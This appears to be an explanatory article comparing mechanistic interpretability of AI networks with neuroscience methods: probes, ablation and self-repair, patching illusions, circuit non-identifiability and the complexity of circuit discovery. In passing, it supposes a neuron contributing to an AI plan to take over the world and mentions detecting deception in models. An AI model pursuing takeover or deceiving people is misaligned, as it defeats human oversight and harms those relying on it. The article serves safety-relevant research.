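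Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports their decision to focus on strong activations, but a small average increase could hide large errors on a few unusual inputs. The researchers also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

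They also addressed two other objections to studying neurons. Earlier work suggested that the same concept looks different in different layers, but when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs mostly kept their meaning. Researchers had also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agreed, but found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read it.

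Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers may understand part of what each neuron does and still miss what neurons do together. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Cammarata replies that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, where each answer limits the others. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced show that this can work for short tasks. Cammarata says the idea that this approach might solve most of interpretability is highly speculative.

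*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that explanations must work on text unlike the text used to find them. People want to understand AI models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The post suggests testing explanations on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn as it reads. Gao and Ganguli made a similar point about neuroscience, where simple tasks can make complicated circuits look simple.

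So far, neurons have the same practical weakness as SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than a keyword search, and they needed no labels. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. A researcher could reasonably use neurons for some jobs and keep using probes for others.

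Even if most neurons are easy to interpret, researchers still need to know how to divide a network into circuits. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, much as organisms do in evolution. It concludes that the boundaries of a circuit, which at first seemed a technical detail, are the main source of confusion. Researchers face the same problem when they try to work out which of a chip's transistors form an adder.

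### Is a theory of deep learning emerging?

Some researchers look for a theory of how networks learn, rather than an explanation of one trained network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is already taking shape and calls it "learning mechanics". Its evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, laws relating a network's size to its performance, and patterns that recur in very different networks. The theory would describe average properties of a network and its training, and make numerical predictions that experiments could disprove.

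The size of the steps in training is a good example. Suppose a weight is a distance x from its best value and the error is ½sx², where s measures how steeply the error curves. The slope is sx, so a training step of size η changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηs is between −1 and 1, so s must be less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If s is 15, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5 and the weight settles. If s is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5 and the weight swings further away each time.

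In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the steepest curvature in real networks during training. When they used all the training examples at every step, the curvature often rose to about 2/η and stayed close to it, while the error continued to fall. The simple calculation gives the right number but cannot explain why training doesn't break down at that curvature. Later theorists showed that the swings push the network towards less curved regions.

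Complete access helped because researchers could measure the curvature throughout training and repeat the experiment on many networks. But they also needed the calculation to know that they should compare the curvature with 2/η. Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the axon similarly combined measurement and theory.

Learning mechanics is closer to a theory in the strict sense than any dictionary of features is. It also fits Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion that learning may have a compact theory even if a trained network does not. Its current results concern training as a whole, so they can help an engineer choose a step size but can't show how a particular model tells a cat from a dog. Cammarata's recursive generalization might eventually connect the two kinds of research, since it describes how training shapes individual neurons. So far, he has observed this pattern in many networks but has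 not derived it from the equations of learning.

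## What experiments on AI networks can establish about their mechanisms

Even with complete access to an AI network, researchers may find that an experiment's result fits several explanations. Neuroscientists learned this from misleading results. Hu and colleagues describe several inferences that neuroscientists came to distrust, and find the same problems in research on AI networks.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

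To find out whether a network represents something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, researchers often train a probe to read it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂, and the next layer calculates

3x₁ + 0x₂

A probe can read whatever x₂ carries, yet changing x₂ has no effect on the output.

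Hu and colleagues give examples from neuroscience and AI. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Language models encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property is a poor guide to how much that property affects the model's behaviour.

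Researchers can check whether a network uses some information by removing or changing that information and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". A probe supports only a claim about association, the lowest rung. A claim that the network uses the information needs an intervention, the next rung up. The top rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different.

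### What removing a part reveals

Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. As with the Donkey Kong transistor, we can know either fact without knowing what the part does.

Removing a part can also give the wrong idea of how much it matters. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues discovered this by accident, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. They had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they injected part of the motor cortex with a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, the rats could no longer do it. But one injection damaged a rat's cortex, so Ölveczky destroyed the area with a toxin to see whether permanent loss had the same effect. Rats with permanent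 damage recovered the skill.

The zebra finches described earlier showed the same discrepancy. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) traced it to HVC, a song region that receives signals from the silenced one and adjusts within days of a permanent lesion. Recovery after a lesion is also hard to interpret because, as *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes, the damaged area may never have been directly involved, or another area may have taken over.

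In AI networks, ablation often makes a part look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This is called self-repair, but the model does not relearn anything, since its weights stay the same. The later layers produce different output because they receive different input.

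*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates after researchers remove an attention head. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the model's score for the correct next word. If the direct effect is 0.5 and nothing else changes, removing the head should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose when they removed a helpful head.

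Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2%. The score changes by

0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

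In this example, rescaling alone accounts for nearly all the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it accounts for perhaps 30% in real models.

Some parts of a network also work against others all the time. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small names the indirect object of a sentence. Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, while two later heads lower the score of whatever the model is about to predict. When the researchers removed the copying heads, the two later heads had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the self-repair, the network's compensation for the removed heads.

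Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. They gave four language models statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons instead of simply removing it. They set its strength, λ, to 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no difference between true and false, and −1 for the opposite signal. They found that a later part's contribution to the verdict was roughly

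E = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for that part. Suppose b is 1 and γ is −3. The part normally contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal disappears, it contributes 1. A researcher who made only this comparison might conclude that the part had stepped in to help, although it follows the same rule before and after.

Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the core neurons, with 52 working against them and 16 reinforcing them. Lines fitted to the parts' contributions at three signal strengths also predicted their contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence against Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. But the evidence comes mainly from one simple task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for their connection to words such as "true"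 and "false", so opposition may be less common elsewhere in the models.

### Choosing the wrong unit

Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to study (neurons, features, circuits or population activity) as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron can check whether the rest of the population carries the same information. One who finds a pattern in a population can check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. Either answer is possible, since researchers have found individual units in image networks that look meaningful and change the output when manipulated.

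Features that look alike can do different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that features can respond most strongly to similar text and promote similar words, yet have different effects on the model. In another case, two groups of features seemed to share a mechanism, but researchers traced their connections and found two mechanisms.

Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across models of different sizes, although different components carried it out. Similarly, separately trained SAEs can find different features that together cover much the same set of activation patterns, just as one person can describe any position on a map using north and east while another uses northeast and northwest. In such cases, a researcher who treated the individual features as the network's real parts would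 have picked the wrong unit.

### When several explanations fit the same network

Identifiability means that the available evidence singles out one explanation, which it often doesn't in brain research. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that different causal models can fit the same observations, and sometimes the same intervention results. Physical and ethical limits on stimulating the brain make it hard to rule out any of these models.

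In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether complete access to a network solves this problem. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit and every way of interpreting it as logic gates. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the function perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

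A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network with inputs A and B first calculates P, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and Q, which is 1 only if both are. It then combines P and Q to get the output. The last two columns give two interpretations of that final step.

| A | B | P | Q | "P and not Q" | "Exactly one of P and Q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
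| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations always agree because Q is never 1 when P is 0. If the network also has a spare neuron that calculates P, and the output needs only one of the two neurons, a researcher could include either or both in the circuit. That gives three circuits with two interpretations each, or six explanations of a function with only four possible inputs.

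An intervention can distinguish between the two interpretations. If both inputs are 1 and a researcher forces P to 0, "P and not Q" predicts an output of 0, while "exactly one of P and Q" predicts 1. But the network never enters that state without intervention, so both interpretations describe its normal operation correctly.

Méloux and colleagues also started with possible algorithms and searched the network for activity that matched them. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match in several places. So even when a proposed algorithm fits a network, a different one might fit equally well.

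Nobody can check every explanation of a language model in this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a pilot study, on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, that considered 12 candidate neurons at a time, which have only 4,096 (2¹²) possible subsets. But the researchers chose neurons that mattered individually, so they may have missed some that matter only in combination. They could not repeat the test on the 32-billion-parameter model that had inspired it, because it did not fit in their hardware's memory.

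### How many experiments does it take to find a circuit?

Suppose an experimenter can silence any set of neurons and see whether an animal still performs a behaviour, and wants to find the smallest set that can produce it with all the others silenced. Even the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* have 2³⁰² possible subsets, a number with 91 digits.

Ramaswamy (2019) proved in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* that, unless P = NP, no shortcut to understanding neural circuits works for every circuit. A shortcut here is a way to avoid checking every possibility, as a navigation app does when it finds the shortest route. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P does not equal NP, Ramaswamy concludes, the number of experiments needed in the worst case grows exponentially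 with the number of neurons. This holds even with the connectome and an exact simulation of the circuit, so complete access doesn't remove the problem.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar results for simple artificial networks of a kind also found inside transformers. In the worst case, it is hard to find the smallest set of neurons that reproduces even one output, or the smallest set whose removal changes it. This remains hard when the network has fewer layers or when an approximate answer would do. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail on other inputs.

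An easier goal is to find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential. The experimenter puts the neurons in a line and silences the first half. If the behaviour survives, the experimenter silences more neurons in the next experiment, and otherwise fewer. Each experiment halves the remaining range, until silencing one more neuron stops the behaviour. This takes about ten experiments for 1,000 neurons, and Ramaswamy estimates about 40 for a brain with 100 billion. But the resulting circuit may include billions of neurons that contribute nothing.

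According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), ensuring that every remaining part of a circuit is individually essential can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of parts. For 1,000 parts, that is on the order of a million tests, compared with ten for a less tidy circuit. Even then, removing two parts together might leave the behaviour intact, so the circuit could still contain a smaller one.

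AI researchers can run many more tests than neuroscientists can. Ramaswamy points out that most of the animals he considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their average lifespan, so an experimenter could not test every neuron in one animal even at one per second. AI researchers can run copies of a network in parallel, which makes a million tests of a small model feasible, though not 2³⁰² tests.

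These proofs show that some circuits are extremely hard to find, but the circuits in trained networks may not be among them, because training might produce structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some of these problems can be turned into a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve in practice, even though its worst cases are hard. Still, they doubt that circuits in trained networks are easy to find, because current search methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the full model. This evidence is fairly weak, since poor methods could fail even if the circuits were easy to find.

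### When an intervention creates the effect it finds

Researchers often locate a function in a network by patching, which means replacing some of the activity produced by one input with activity from another. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" after researchers patch in activity from a picture of a dog, that activity seems to be how the network tells the two animals apart. But such a result can be a localization illusion, in which researchers attribute a function to the wrong part of the network.

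In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how such an illusion can arise. In a simplified version, neuron D's activation differs between cats and dogs, but no other part of the network uses it. Neuron M can affect the answer, but its activation is 0 for both animals. The network tells cats and dogs apart somewhere else.

| | D | M | D + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
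| Dog | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cat after patching | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A researcher might suspect that neurons D and M together represent the animal, and patch the direction in which both change equally. To move D + M from the cat's value to the dog's, the patch subtracts 1 from each neuron. This changes M from 0 to −1, a value it never has for either animal, and the network's answer changes. The researcher might then conclude that the network uses this direction to distinguish cats from dogs, although it normally doesn't.

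In this case, changing D and M separately exposes the mistake. Giving the cat only the dog's value of D has no effect, and neither does giving it only the dog's value of M. This check is harder when a direction involves thousands of neurons. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues also objected that some good explanations would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so failing their test doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong.

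Conclusions from patching depend on the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions. It notes that the best-known study of GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects did not state whether the circuit included every causal pathway.

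Even when researchers correctly locate where a language model stores a fact, they may not know where best to edit it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where a standard method located it. The method's results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that neuroscientists should treat these results as a warning, because they also infer what neurons do by stimulating or silencing them.

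### Better tests of methods and explanations

Interpretability researchers can build networks with known mechanisms and test their methods on them, much as Jonas and Kording used the chip. In 2023, Google DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know which parts carry out each step and can count how many of them a method finds. Tracr's networks are much tidier than trained ones, so other researchers constrain networks to follow a known algorithm during training.

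Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on more realistic networks. Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. It tests how well methods find the connections a language model needs for a task and where a model represents a particular quantity. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons at locating quantities, while a method trained on the known values of the quantity did best. But nobody knows the true circuits of most of the models in the benchmark, so the scores mainly measure whether a method's answers predict the effects of interventions, and several different explanations might predict those effects.

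Random controls can show whether a result is special. For example, SAEs scored similarly on trained models and on models with random weights. Researchers who propose a circuit should compare it with random groups of the same number of components. If removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and removing random groups lowers it by 0 to 5, the circuit matters, but it may not if removing some random groups lowers accuracy by 25. The pilot study of neuron circuits used only one random group for each question, so it could not show how much the effect of removal varies among random groups.

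Network neuroscience, which studies the brain as a network of connected regions, has used null models as controls for two decades. Researchers often compare a brain's wiring with a version in which the connections are shuffled but each region keeps the same number of them. If highly connected regions link to one another just as often in the shuffled version, that pattern needs no special explanation. *A Path Already Walked*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests eight ways to adapt the field's tools to transformers and states what result would show that each had failed. It reports no experiments on transformers, so nobody yet knows whether the tools will work there.

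An explanation should also predict results that researchers did not use to develop it. According to The Transmitter's article, simplified descriptions of a network can fit its training data well but fail on data of a different kind. Ahmad and colleagues' straight-line rule for self-repair passed a test at new signal strengths within the normal range, but when they pushed the signal further than a full reversal, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

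Predictions are most informative when they follow from what a part supposedly does. If an attention head copies the name Mary to the output, replacing Mary with Anna in the head's input should raise Anna's score. A general disruption could lower Mary's score but would be much less likely to raise Anna's.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers think the search for a single correct explanation is misguided. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to the idea that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the correct one. On this view, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. Someone trying to detect deception may need to divide the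 network differently from someone trying to control its output. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that good predictions and successful interventions may be enough for practical purposes.

This is convincing for descriptions at different levels. Descriptions of a chip in terms of transistors, logic gates or instructions can all be correct because they are consistent with one another. It is less convincing for explanations that disagree at the same level. In the XOR example, someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use either interpretation of the final step. But an engineer who wants to remove P needs to know which interpretation is right, because they predict opposite outputs after the removal when both inputs are 1.
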